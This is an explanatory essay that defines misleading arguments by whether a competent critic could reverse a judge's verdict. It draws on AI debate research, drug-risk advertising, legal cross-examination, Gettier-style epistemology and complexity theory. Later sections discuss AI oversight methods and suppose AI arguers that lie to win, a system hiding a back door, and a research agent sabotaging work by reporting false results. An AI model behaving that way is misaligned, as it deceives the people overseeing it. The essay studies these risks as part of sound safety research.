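# Defining misleading arguments by what a competent critic could expose

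## What makes an argument misleading when nobody can check the answer?

An argument is misleading, in the ordinary sense, when it leads the listener to a wrong conclusion. To apply that test, someone has to know the right conclusion. Nobody does for many questions, such as whether a new tax will do more good than harm, whether a patient should accept a treatment with side effects, or whether a very long computer program contains a hidden fault. One proposed definition avoids this requirement by calling an argument misleading if a capable critic could respond to it and so lead the same listener to the opposite conclusion.

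The *judge* is the person or AI model that hears the argument and has to decide. The *verdict* is the judge's answer, such as "guilty" or "take the drug", or the probability the judge gives that answer. A *critic* is anyone who responds to the argument by trying to show the judge a flaw in it. *Ground truth* is a correct answer that someone can establish without relying on the judge's verdict, just as a calculator can be used to find the correct sum regardless of what a pupil wrote.

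Interest in cases where nobody can check the answer comes largely from AI research. Developers train AI models partly on people's judgments of their output, and the models often have more relevant knowledge than those people. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell just from reading it whether it will run. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, call this difficulty "expertise-limited verification" and list it among five bottlenecks in human supervision. If training rewards whatever such a judge approves, it can reward bad arguments along with good ones, and nobody has an answer key to tell them apart.

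### How researchers recognise an input that fools a classifier

Machine learning already has a precise notion of a misleading input. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs. An *adversarial input* (usually called an "adversarial example") is one designed to make the classifier err. In the standard illustration, a researcher takes a photograph of a panda and adds noise too faint to see. People still see a panda, but the classifier labels the image "gibbon".

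A textbook, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), states the idea with two functions. Write h for the classifier under attack and g for the ground truth, which assigns every image its correct label. An altered image x′ is then an adversarial example to the original image x if it meets three conditions:

- x′ differs from x by no more than some small distance δ;
- the correct label has stayed the same, so g(x′) = g(x);
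- the classifier gets the original right and the altered version wrong, so h(x) = g(x) but h(x′) ≠ g(x′).

The last condition needs g to define "right" and "wrong". Without g, we could say only that the classifier gives two images different labels. The textbook interprets g as the way a human would classify the data.

That definition works when the target is a machine. If the target is a person, h and g become the same function, so h(x′) can never differ from g(x′) and nothing could count as fooling anyone. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) pointed out this problem in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, because they wanted to build adversarial images for people. They instead measured error against the label people had given the clean image, assuming that a small alteration does not change what the picture shows. When they flashed altered pictures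 at 38 volunteers for about 63 milliseconds each, the alterations influenced which class the volunteers chose.

The researchers in that experiment kept the alterations small enough that a person with unlimited time would still name the original class, so a hurried viewer's mistake was a mistake by the standard of an unhurried one. In his talk *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow cautions that human labels may be the best available approximation to the truth about an image, but human perception does not define that truth, since people fall for optical illusions too.

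Misleading arguments are harder to define than misleading pictures. The question "Should the city build a tram?" has no clean original with a label that everyone accepts, and extra time alone may leave the judge just as unsure. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) acknowledged this difficulty in passing in *AI safety via debate*. Their proposed scheme rewards no participant for fooling the human judge, and they were glad of this partly because "we do not know what that means a priori".

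### The definition in plain words

The critic-based definition supplies a meaning by comparing the judge's verdict with another verdict from the same judge:

*An argument is misleading to a judge if a competent critic, by answering it in front of that judge, could lead the judge to reverse the verdict.*

A *reversal* is a change to the opposite verdict. To apply the definition, imagine that the judge hears the argument and decides, that the critic then replies, and that the judge decides again. If the second decision contradicts the first, the argument was misleading. No step requires anyone to know the correct answer. The word "could" matters, because the critic need not actually turn up: an argument that nobody bothered to answer is still misleading if a competent reply would have overturned it. (An exact statement also has to deal with the first arguer's reply to the critic, which might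 turn the judge back again.)

Much depends on what makes a critic competent, and there are two main candidates.

A *stronger trusted judge* is a critic who is better informed or more able than the judge, and whom the definition assumes to be honest. The idea behind it appears in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), where Irving and Askell wrote that people give unreliable answers because they are biased, lack specialist knowledge and have limited time and ability to think. One could define the right answer as the one a person would give without those limits, a condition philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Nobody can consult that improved person, but a doctor, an auditor or a colleague with another week to spend can partly stand in. Irving and Askell doubted whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people, who reach moral judgments in messy and inconsistent ways,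 and some of that doubt applies to a definition that relies on a stronger judge.

An *opposing arguer with equal access* argues the other side with the same skill, evidence and computing power as the first arguer. Here the definition assumes nothing about honesty, but it requires the arguers to be evenly matched, since an arguer who far outclasses the opponent may tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. Irving and colleagues proposed making the match even by having two copies of one AI model argue against each other.

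### A true statement about strokes

Suppose an advertisement says, truthfully, that a drug "halves the risk of stroke". A patient reads it and decides to take the drug. A critic then adds that the risk falls from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The patient now decides not to take it, because a reduction of 1 in 1,000 isn't worth the price and the daily pill to them.

The patient is the judge and "take the drug" is the verdict. The critic reversed that verdict, so the advertisement was misleading to this patient. The critic's sentence could have come from a pharmacist (a stronger trusted judge) or from a rival firm's copywriter with the same trial report (an opposing arguer with equal access).

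The figures are invented, but they are very similar to an example in the FDA's *Presenting Quantitative Efficacy and Risk Information in Direct-to-Consumer (DTC) Promotional Labeling* (2023), non-binding guidance from the US drug regulator. In that example, 1% of treated patients in a trial had a stroke, compared with 2% of the others, and a firm wants to advertise the 50% reduction on television. The FDA recommends that the firm show the two absolute percentages, which are in effect the critic's reply, right beside the 50% figure and just as prominently, because consumers may find the relative figure harder to understand and more favourable.

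There is good evidence that the choice of figure affects people's decisions. In *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 2,978 people to one of six descriptions of the same benefit from statins, which are pills that lower cholesterol. All six were based on a 6% risk of heart disease over ten years, which the pills cut by 30%. Of the people who saw the relative reduction, 74% chose to take statins, compared with 51% to 56% in the five groups that saw the benefit in absolute terms. An older study, which Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) cite in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, found a much wider gap for a hypothetical medicine, 57% against 15%.

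These were comparisons between formats, and each person in the statin trial saw only one format before deciding, so nobody there changed their mind after hearing a critic. The trial does establish that about a fifth of people would decide differently depending on which true description they saw, and it suggests that most would not. A patient who dreads strokes may want the drug even for one chance in a thousand, and for that patient the advertisement was not misleading. So under this definition, whether an argument is misleading always depends on who is judging it. Calling an advertisement misleading without qualification requires a further rule about how many readers, or which readers, would have to change their minds after hearing a critic.

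The example also has no known correct answer to whether this patient should take the drug. Researchers can measure stroke rates, but the right choice depends on how much the patient minds strokes, costs and daily pills, which is why Carling and colleagues describe the statin choice as "preference sensitive". Researchers can still compare the patient's first decision with the patient's own second decision.

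In the story, the advertiser and the critic both made only true statements. Farmer and colleagues make the same observation about news reports. One report can say that a drug cuts risk "by half" and another that it cuts risk "by one percentage point", and both can accurately describe the same finding. A rule against false statements would therefore allow the advertisement, but the critic-based definition counts it as misleading. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, apply this point to AI systems that argue before a judge. An arguer who makes only correct claims still chooses which ones to present, in what order and with what framing. The researchers worry most about arguers who use that freedom to shape what the judge learns about some *other* matter, while the verdict on the official question stays correct. The definition would not cover this because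 there is no verdict to reverse, unless somebody thinks to ask the judge about the other matter too.

The definition also doesn't require intent to deceive. The copywriter may have sincerely thought "halves the risk" was the clearest wording. Farmer and colleagues suggest that headline writers like relative figures because they grab attention, and perhaps because absolute ones seem wordy or unclear, neither of which amounts to lying. Leaving out intent has practical importance for AI systems. Irving and Askell note that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people rate best. Such a system could produce plausible wrong answers without deceiving anyone in the usual sense, and a definition that required intent would not cover them.

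### Where the idea comes from

Courts have long worked with something similar, since jurors did not witness the crime and cannot look up who did it, but they can watch the opposing side question the witnesses. The U.S. Supreme Court's *California v. Green* (1970) repeats the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore's description of cross-examination as the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". The opinion also discusses the 1603 trial of Sir Walter Raleigh, who was accused of treason largely on the statements of a man named Cobham, who had implicated him in a plot to seize the throne. Cobham had since retracted in writing, and Raleigh believed that Cobham would now testify in his favour. After a long dispute, the court convicted Raleigh without calling Cobham. The case against Raleigh was misleading in the critic-based sense only if Cobham's appearance would have changed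 the verdict, and nobody can now find that out. The definition replaces an unknown answer with an unknown reaction to criticism, which is usually, but not always, easier to test.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill made the general argument that human judgment deserves reliance only because people can correct it when it goes wrong, and so only while they have the means to correct it. He thought people could presume an opinion true if it had survived every chance to refute it, but should not assume it true in order to deny others that chance. This is why he wrote, "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Mill thought a teacher's summary of the opposing case was not enough. People have to hear it from those who believe it and argue it as hard as they can, which is close to the modern idea of an opposing arguer. If no such opponents exist, Mill wanted people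 to imagine their best arguments, as the Catholic Church appoints a devil's advocate to speak against a candidate for sainthood. He acknowledged that even an opinion that has met every challenge so far is "far enough from certainty still".

In 2018 Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, adapted the old practice into a way of training AI systems, which they called *debate*. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information as the winner, and the other loses. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may well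 lean a different way after each statement. The exchange ends when one agent resigns because it sees nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind.

Each agent acts as the other's critic, so the judge only has to follow the one line of dispute that two skilled opponents thought worth pursuing, not survey the whole subject. Mill thought mathematics didn't need opponents because all the argument there is on one side, but Irving and colleagues apply debate to it too. They imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One agent says that the first mistake is a particular lemma on page 1729, the other defends the lemma, and they keep narrowing the disagreement until it comes down to a single inference simple enough for the judge to check.

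All of this depends on the proposal's central claim that in such a contest "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The critic-based definition also depends on this claim if it is to track the truth as well as the judge's changes of mind. If the claim holds, an honest opponent of equal skill can overturn a false argument, and the definition will correctly identify misleading arguments. Otherwise, a false argument can stand because no critic exposes it, or a clever critic can overturn a sound one. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical question whose answer might vary by setting. The titles of two recent studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), suggest that it remains unsettled.

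## How can the definition be stated exactly?

Write J(a) for the judge's verdict after hearing an argument a, and J(a, c) for the verdict after a critic has answered with a reply c. The plain-words definition then becomes a short formula:

*a misleads J if there is a reply c such that J(a, c) ≠ J(a).*

We call this the *simple reversal* test. If the judge gives a probability, anything above 0.5 counts as "yes" and anything below it counts as "no", so a reversal means crossing 0.5.

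Far too many arguments count as misleading on this test, because a good enough liar could talk people out of the conclusions of most sound ones. Suppose a pharmacist correctly tells a patient that an antibiotic won't help with a cold, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics kill only bacteria. The patient decides not to take one. A critic then invents a large new trial that found this antibiotic effective against cold viruses, and the patient believes the critic and asks for the pills. The critic has reversed the verdict, so by the formula the pharmacist misled the patient.

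A better fix than allowing only true replies is to consider what the first arguer can say next. If only true replies were allowed, somebody would have to know which replies are true, and the point of using a critic was to manage without that knowledge. True replies can also mislead a judge, as the case of Tom Grabit below shows.

### When the last speaker always wins

Suppose a councillor has to decide whether a factory killed the fish in a river. Before anyone speaks, the councillor puts the probability that it did at 0.4. The first arguer points out that the fish died the day after the factory flushed its tanks, and the probability rises to 0.8. A critic answers that the night the fish died was the hottest of the year and that warm water holds less oxygen, and the probability falls to 0.3. The first arguer replies that fish just upstream of the factory survived the same heat, and the probability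 rises to 0.75.

All three statements could be true, yet the verdict goes from "yes" to "no" to "yes", each time agreeing with whoever spoke last. By the simple reversal test, the opening argument was misleading because a reply took the councillor from 0.8 to 0.3. The critic's reply was also misleading, because the next statement took the councillor from 0.3 to 0.75. If the critic can add that the upstream stretch is deeper and cooler, the point about the upstream fish may be misleading as well. The test can't distinguish between the sides in any lively dispute if both count as misleading.

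Irving and colleagues wrote that one way their debate scheme could fail is if each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end of the debate. Researchers can at least measure this problem by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement.

Their one small experiment also shows that speaking order can matter when the judge is a machine. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels of it to a classifier, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. With four pixels in all, the truthful program won 51% of games when it moved first and 68% when it moved last. When the other program had to name its false digit in advance and could not change it later, order mattered much less in this game, with the truthful program winning 84% of the time when it moved first and 87% when it moved last.

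### Requiring the reversal to last

A *stable reversal* is one that no further reply from the first arguer could undo. Writing r for such a reply, the improved definition is:

*a misleads J if there is a reply c such that, for every answer r the first arguer could give, J(a, c, r) ≠ J(a).*

Logicians write this pattern as ∃c ∀r, meaning "there is a c such that for all r". Staying silent counts as one possible r, so c must also change the verdict on its own.

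The critic's remark about the hot night does not produce a stable reversal, because the point about the upstream fish brought the councillor back to "yes". The factory argument may still be misleading if the critic has a better objection. Suppose the factory's log dates the flushing to two days after the fish died, and nothing the first arguer can say gets the councillor back above 0.5. Then the critic has a stable reversal. In the antibiotic case, the pharmacist can ask to see the trial. If the critic can't produce it and the patient goes back to the first decision, the pharmacist's advice was not misleading.

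This version still misclassifies some arguments. A critic can tell a lie that no reply can expose, and a sound argument will then count as misleading. The words "for every answer r" also allow dishonest answers. The first arguer might falsely say that the critic forged the log, and if the councillor believes it, a misleading argument will not count as misleading. The critic needs a chance to respond to that answer too.

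### Longer exchanges

Let the critic and the first arguer go on alternating for a fixed number of rounds. The definition now says that a misleads J if

*there is a c₁ such that for every r₁ there is a c₂ such that for every r₂ … J's final verdict differs from J(a).*

This works like a "White to mate in three" chess problem. The critic needs a good move for every move the other side might make. A critic who has all these moves has what game theorists call a winning strategy.

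*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses the same alternating pattern to state when a debate works: the honest side must be able to force the correct outcome whatever the dishonest side does. The critic-based definition has the same logical form but depends only on which side can force the judge's verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct. If the number of rounds is fixed and the judge always responds to the same words in the same way, exactly one side has a winning strategy, so the definition always gives an answer: either the critic can force a reversal or the first arguer can prevent one.

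That answer may reflect the judge's habits more than the argument. If a judge always sides with the last speaker, no argument is ever misleading when the first arguer speaks last, as in the formula above, and every argument is misleading when the critic does. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) rules out such judges with a uniqueness condition, under which exactly one answer to each question has a defence that beats every response. The responder speaks last in that set-up, so neither answer has such a defence if the judge always sides with the last speaker, and both do if the judge always sticks with the first thing said. A reasonable counterpart for the critic-based definition is to require that, once the exchange is long enough, adding rounds no longer changes which side can win.

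The closest definition in the literature comes from decision analysis, where a consultant helps a client make up their mind. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (Cailloux and Meinard, 2018) defines one argument as *trumping* another if the client thinks it makes the other ineffective. A *decisive* argument is one that no argument ever trumps. A claim is *untenable* for the client if every argument for it meets a decisive counter-argument. In the paper's example, a client expects rain because the forecast predicts it. "Forecasts are often wrong" trumps that argument, and "but they are more often right than wrong" trumps the objection. The client could then combine the forecast and the answer to the objection into one argument, which might be decisive.

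A first arguer can sometimes avoid a reversal by including r in a from the start. The short and long arguments support the same claim, but the simple reversal test classifies only the short one as misleading. Stable reversal classifies both the same way, which is an advantage.

Cailloux and Meinard also prove that, under certain conditions, every claim is either untenable or *justifiable*, meaning that some decisive argument supports it. Two of these conditions are that no argument has infinitely many counter-arguments and that no chain of counter-arguments runs on forever or loops back on itself. A councillor who could keep swinging between 0.3 and 0.8 indefinitely would violate the second. Another difficulty in their framework is that people's reactions change with their mood and with whatever else they have in mind. A consultant can find out only how the client reacts now, but a decisive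 argument has to hold up in every such state. Similarly, seeing one judge change a verdict once doesn't establish that the reversal is stable.

### The ladder from P to PSPACE

The alternation of "there is" and "for every" also measures how hard a question is. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, has a hierarchy built from this pattern. Irving and colleagues used it to estimate how much debate could help a weak judge. They replaced the human with a program H that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then asked which questions H could settle when given more and more statements about a question q.

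| Statements heard | The answer is "yes" if | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| none | H accepts q | P |
| one | there is an x such that H accepts (q, x) | NP |
| two | there is an x such that for every y, H accepts (q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| a fixed number n | the same alternation holds with n statements | ΣₙP |
| a number that grows polynomially with q | the same alternation holds at that length | PSPACE |

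P contains the questions the judge can answer alone. NP contains those whose answer the judge can check once somebody supplies it, such as a school timetable that satisfies a long list of constraints. Choosing the best holiday destination has the two-statement pattern, because it means finding a destination x such that, for every rival y, the judge still prefers x. PSPACE contains every question a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

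Both versions of the definition have a place on this ladder. Simple reversal has the form "there is a c", like NP, so a single successful reply proves that an argument was misleading in that sense. Stable reversal has the form "there is a c such that for every r". No single exchange can prove it, because a first arguer who fails to win the judge back may have missed a better answer, and one who succeeds may have faced a critic who chose the wrong reply. An experiment with real people therefore gives evidence about stable reversal only to the extent that both sides argued well. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur who can't evaluate a single move can still learn which of two professionals is stronger by watching them play.

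Their theorem concerns the bottom row of the table. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom a perfectly played debate, with polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose the first arguer claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge has no time to count them. But the first arguer must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is false. The critic picks a false one, and the first arguer has to split that half the same way. After about 20 halvings, they are disagreeing about whether one particular number is prime. The judge only has to check about 20 additions and test that number.

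The judge may need to read very little. In one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocols, one side writes out every step of a calculation and the other claims that one step is wrong. The judge reads that step's number, its result and its two inputs. This takes log₂ s + 3 bits for a calculation of s steps, or 23 bits for about a million steps.

Irving and colleagues' theorem assumes that the arguers have unlimited computing power, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls too strong an assumption. Later work, most recently *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), gives guarantees for arguers with limited computing power, but on a narrower class of problems.

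The arguers must also play optimally. Lechner and colleagues point out that a winning strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it, so a critic who could expose an argument in this mathematical sense may never do so in practice.

Finally, the judge has to be consistent and make few errors. The theorem lets us choose a judge to suit the problem, but we can't choose how people think. Li and colleagues observe that all earlier theory treats human judgment as a black box that gives a fixed answer to each question, which excludes a councillor whose answer depends on who spoke last. Even occasional errors by the judge can cause many more mistakes. Lechner and colleagues studied arguers who have to *learn* the right answers from the judge's rulings. They constructed problems on which the best learner makes at most d mistakes if the judge never errs, but on which k wrong rulings force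 any learner to make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, the error rate can fall to roughly the rate of wrong feedback.

Irving and colleagues call their own complexity results "analogies only", and I think that's right. To me, the most useful lesson from these results is that the definition tracks the truth if critics can find the flaws and the judge can recognise a flaw once the dispute is small enough.

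Real debates also have to stop long before anyone has tried every possible reply. Under Irving and colleagues' stopping rule, a debate ends when an arguer resigns because they no longer expect to change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence doesn't count, and the judge in their holiday example could have felt sure after every statement. A resignation is better evidence that the judge's verdict is stable, because it comes from the arguer with the most reason to look for another reply. But it is only a forecast, and a weak arguer may resign when a stronger one would have won.

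### Tom Grabit and his mother

Philosophers met a very similar problem when they tried to define knowledge. An old definition of knowledge is justified true belief, but in 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that this is not enough. de Almeida and Fett (2016), in *Defeasibility and Gettierization*, discuss a typical case from the philosopher John Turri. Dr. Lamb's student Linus drives a Lamborghini to campus every day and shows her a title with his name on it, so she concludes that at least one of her students owns a Lamborghini. Linus borrowed the car from a cousin with the same name and birthdate, but another of her students happens to own one. Dr. Lamb's belief is true and justified, yet most philosophers would say it isn't knowledge.

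The *defeasibility theory* explains why by defining knowledge as justified true belief that no further truth would undermine. If Dr. Lamb learned that Linus doesn't own the car, she would lose her reason for the belief, so her belief was never knowledge. A truth that would undermine a justification is called a *defeater*.

Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson found in 1969 that this simple version excludes too much. In their example, which Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson's "Knowledge"* (2013) discusses in detail, a professor sees a student called Tom Grabit steal a book from the library. Elsewhere, Tom's mother says that Tom was not in the library and that his twin brother John was the thief. It is true that she said this, and a professor who heard about it but knew nothing else about her would no longer be justified in blaming Tom. But the mother is a pathological liar and there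 is no twin, so surely the professor knew all along that Tom took the book.

The mother's remark is a *misleading defeater*, a true statement that removes a person's justification for a true belief. Lehrer and Paxson repaired their definition by counting a truth as a defeater only if the person is justified in believing it to be false. Dr. Lamb is justified in believing that Linus owns the car, so the truth that Linus doesn't own it counts as a defeater. The mother's remark doesn't count, because the professor has no view about what she said. They added a clause to prevent her remark from counting when it is combined with an unrelated truth that the professor reasonably disbelieves.

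The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes two other repairs. Peter Klein requires that a genuine defeater not depend on a falsehood. The mother's remark fails this test because it undermines the professor's justification only by falsely suggesting that Tom has a twin. John Barker, John Pollock and Marshall Swain require instead that no further truth defeat the defeater. The fact that the mother was lying defeats her remark, so the professor's justification survives.

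Mattey (2002), in *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7*, presents Pollock's version as a game. A critic may raise any truth against a claim, and a second critic may answer the first with another truth. The claim stands if it is still justified after all the objections and rebuttals. This is almost the same as the stable reversal test, except that it uses truths instead of replies.

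### Does stability solve the same problem?

In the simplest version of the Grabit case, the professor says "I saw Tom take it", and the judge believes him. The critic reports what Tom's mother said, and the judge changes sides. The professor answers that she is a liar and that Tom has no twin, and the judge changes back. The critic's reversal is not stable, so the professor's argument is not misleading.

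Suppose that only the mother's doctor knows about her condition, and the doctor keeps it confidential. The result under the defeasibility theory doesn't change, because that theory takes every truth into account, whether or not anyone can state it. The critic-based definition was supposed to work without access to every truth. Under that definition, the professor can no longer answer the critic, so the critic's reversal is stable and an honest eyewitness report counts as misleading. Stability therefore protects a sound argument against a misleading defeater only when someone defending it knows the missing fact and can get the judge to accept it.

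Turri found a different difficulty, which also applies here. He read the theory as saying that a justification survives if, for every fact that undermines it, some further fact makes the belief justified again. Dr. Lamb would then count as knowing that one of her students owns a Lamborghini. Linus, the student she thinks owns one, is a fraud, which undermines her reason, but the woman in the back row does own one, which makes the belief justified again. As de Almeida and Fett note, the same reasoning would make every Gettier case count as knowledge.

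They answer, following Klein, that the fact about the woman in the back row *creates* a new justification rather than *restoring* the old one. A fact can restore the old justification only if it contradicts the falsehood through which the defeater works, as "there is no twin" does. Nothing can restore a justification that rests on Linus's performance.

Stable reversal needs the same distinction. Suppose Linus's performance convinces a judge, a critic exposes it, and the first arguer then points to the woman in the back row. The judge returns to "yes", so the definition as stated so far would not count the argument from Linus's car as misleading, although it was worthless. To fix this, r should count only if it answers c, by denying what the critic said or what the judge inferred from it. Irving and colleagues have a similar rule, under which an arguer who abandons one line for another loses.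 For example, an arguer who proposed Alaska and responds to Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!" has admitted defeat. With this restriction, the definition tests the argument itself rather than only whether the verdict can be defended somehow.

Some cases stay unclear even after these repairs. In an example from Gilbert Harman, a woman reads a true newspaper report that a civil-rights leader has been assassinated. She doesn't know that a cover-up has begun and that everyone around her has heard false denials. Mattey reports Harman's estimate that about 10% of people who hear the story say she knows about the killing, 40–50% say she doesn't, and the rest are unsure. Klein suggested that enough denials from normally reliable sources might defeat a justification by themselves, even though they are false. A judge who hears about the denials could likewise reasonably give up a correct verdict, and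 the first arguer might have no reply that would persuade the judge to return to it.

### What a user of the definition has to fix

Anyone applying the definition to a real advertisement or AI model's answer must first decide who may act as critic and what the critic may say. If bribes and threats count as replies, the critic can cause a reversal that has nothing to do with flaws in the argument. One choice is between a stronger trusted judge and an opposing arguer with equal access. Another, based on a distinction that Cailloux and Meinard draw, is whether to count only the arguments available at the time or all the arguments anyone could ever raise. If only available arguments count, a claim that was not misleading last year can become so when a new trial comes out. Counting all possible arguments keeps the answer fixed, but nobody can ever be sure of it.

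The time allowed matters as much. A critic who needs a week to trace a flaw in a long report can't produce a reversal in a ten-minute hearing. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges should reward an arguer who admits, and successfully argues, that a question is too hard to settle. A user of the definition could similarly add a third result, "unresolved at this length", so that running out of time doesn't automatically clear the argument.

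A yes/no threshold is simple but crude. Moving a judge from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a reversal, and moving one from 0.99 to 0.55 doesn't. The alternative is to measure *how* misleading an argument for "yes" is. Write P for the judge's probability. The critic picks the c that will leave it lowest, knowing that the first arguer will then pick the r that raises it most:

*degree to which a misleads J = P(a) − min over c of max over r of P(a, c, r).*

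If the replies about the hot night and the upstream fish were the best available, the factory argument scores 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05, which is hardly misleading. If the critic has the factory's log and the best answer to it leaves the councillor at 0.2, the score is 0.6. Graded scores may also improve the arguers' behaviour. Irving and colleagues warn that when only winning counts, an arguer who is behind has a reason to gamble, possibly by lying. They add that a score could make such gambles lose points on average.

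With many judges, the order of the quantifiers matters again. Suppose 100 people read an advertisement, and one reply would reverse the verdicts of 30 of them while a different reply would reverse the verdicts of another 30. The advertisement misled 60 people if the critic may tailor the reply to each reader, but no single public correction would reverse more than 30 verdicts. A regulator choosing the wording of a warning label needs the figure for a single reply. Irving and colleagues also suggest taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, which may even out individual quirks but can hide a minority whom the argument badly misled.

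The remaining choice is whether the critic must show the judge a reason or the judge may simply defer. The judge in the complexity results trusts neither side and checks the last step personally. People can sometimes do this with material they don't understand. Irving and colleagues describe a judge who knows no category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but can still see that a conclusion about a "free functor" follows from premises both sides accept. Often, though, patients change their minds because a doctor said so, and that may be sensible. If such deference counts as a reversal, the test measures the critic's standing as well as the argument's flaws, and a famous surgeon could make a sound leaflet count as misleading by rejecting it without giving a reason.

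## Should the critic be a stronger judge or an equally informed opponent?

A patient who has read a leaflet recommending knee surgery could show it to two people. One is an experienced surgeon with nothing to gain from the patient's decision. The other sells physiotherapy, has read the same trials as the leaflet's author and wants the patient to choose physiotherapy instead. The surgeon is a stronger trusted judge, and the physiotherapy seller is an opposing arguer with equal access to the evidence. Either might talk the patient out of the operation, but the patient has to trust that the surgeon is honest or that the seller can argue as well as the leaflet's author.

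### How much stronger must the judge be?

More time, expertise or computing power can make a critic stronger, but one can't always replace another. A layperson with a free week can check every sum in a company's accounts and still not recognize an odd way of booking revenue as a warning sign. An auditor would notice it in minutes, but may not have the days needed to add up ten thousand invoices, which a computer can do in a second.

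Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed AI debate, holds that the critic should know everything the arguer knows, a property he calls *ascription universality*. If the critic were only a bit better than the judge, a much better arguer could fool them both. Nobody can look up what a computer program knows, so an observer has to ascribe beliefs to it from how it behaves. If a chess program gives up a pawn to bring its pieces out faster, the observer might say it believes that speed is worth more than a pawn in that position. A universal critic has to be at least as well informed as the arguer under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs.

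"At least as well informed" can't mean closer to the truth on every question, since even a person who learns a new true fact will usually move the wrong way on something. Christiano's definition asks whom an observer would trust after hearing both. Write X for the unknown quantity and E for the observer's expectation of it. The critic *dominates* the arguer if

*E[X | the critic estimates x and the arguer estimates y] = x.*

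Suppose the critic gives a bridge a 30% chance of failing inspection and the arguer gives it 5%. The critic is strong enough only if an observer who knows both estimates settles on 30%, so that the arguer's estimate adds nothing. An observer who settles on 25% thinks the arguer may know something the critic has missed. The observer must also stay with the critic's estimate after learning any simple fact about the two sets of beliefs.

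A critic like this would be very useful against misleading arguments. If an AI system recommends a computer design with a hidden back door, the observer has no reason to expect that the AI knows about the back door and the critic doesn't. But the guarantee depends on the observer. The engineers who build a system may reasonably think its critic is universal, while a customer who knows something they don't may reasonably disagree.

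Researchers can try out weaker versions of this idea with *sandwiching* experiments. They choose a task at which an AI model does better than laypeople but worse than experts. The laypeople try to get good answers with help from the model but not the experts, and the experts then mark the results. In an early test in 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who simply chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model alone or people without it. The experts are stronger trusted judges, but they are used only to mark the final answers. The method can't be used on a model that does better than the experts.

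### A judge who reads every possible debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use a stronger judge that nobody could build. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Their sketch, from the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by reporting false results. They want to argue that training by debate makes the agent's answers mostly correct, but they have no known correct answers to check its research against.

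They compare its answers with the output of an imaginary procedure, M, which writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a human judge, or a simulation of one, rule on every path through the resulting tree. If each speaker has ten possible statements and the debate lasts 12 turns, there are a trillion paths. A person who took one minute over each would need about 1.9 million years. In a real debate, the arguers follow a single path. If both are good at foreseeing where each path leads, the winner should be the side that would have won on the full tree.

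M is stronger than an ordinary judge only in its patience, since each ruling still comes from an ordinary human judgment. Buhl and colleagues therefore treat its correctness as a hypothesis and list several ways in which it could fail:

- Some truths may have no good step-by-step argument. A researcher who has seen hundreds of projects may sense that a new one will fail and be unable to prove it.
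- A false argument can use one word in two senses in different branches. If each judge sees only the end of one path, nobody notices.
- Random mistakes by judges should even out over the course of training, but a bias that most people share will not.
- Training can only approximate M, and on some questions a small change in the probabilities fed into M may change its answer.

They also limit the sketch to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and exclude questions that involve value judgments, which would rule out the patient's decision about the stroke drug in the opening example. They admit that debating a question such as "are there untrue claims in this paper?" might not expose claims that are true but subtly misleading, so even a patient judge has to be asked the right question.

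### What if no stronger judge exists?

An objection to requiring a stronger judge is that there may be no honest judge stronger than the most capable arguers. Christiano accepts that no fixed judge could be stronger than every possible arguer, because for any judge there could be a program with more sophisticated beliefs. The reply is to build a new judge for each arguer by giving people AI assistants that can inspect the arguer's workings. The judge then needs to be only slightly stronger than that arguer, and a more capable arguer also makes more capable assistants available.

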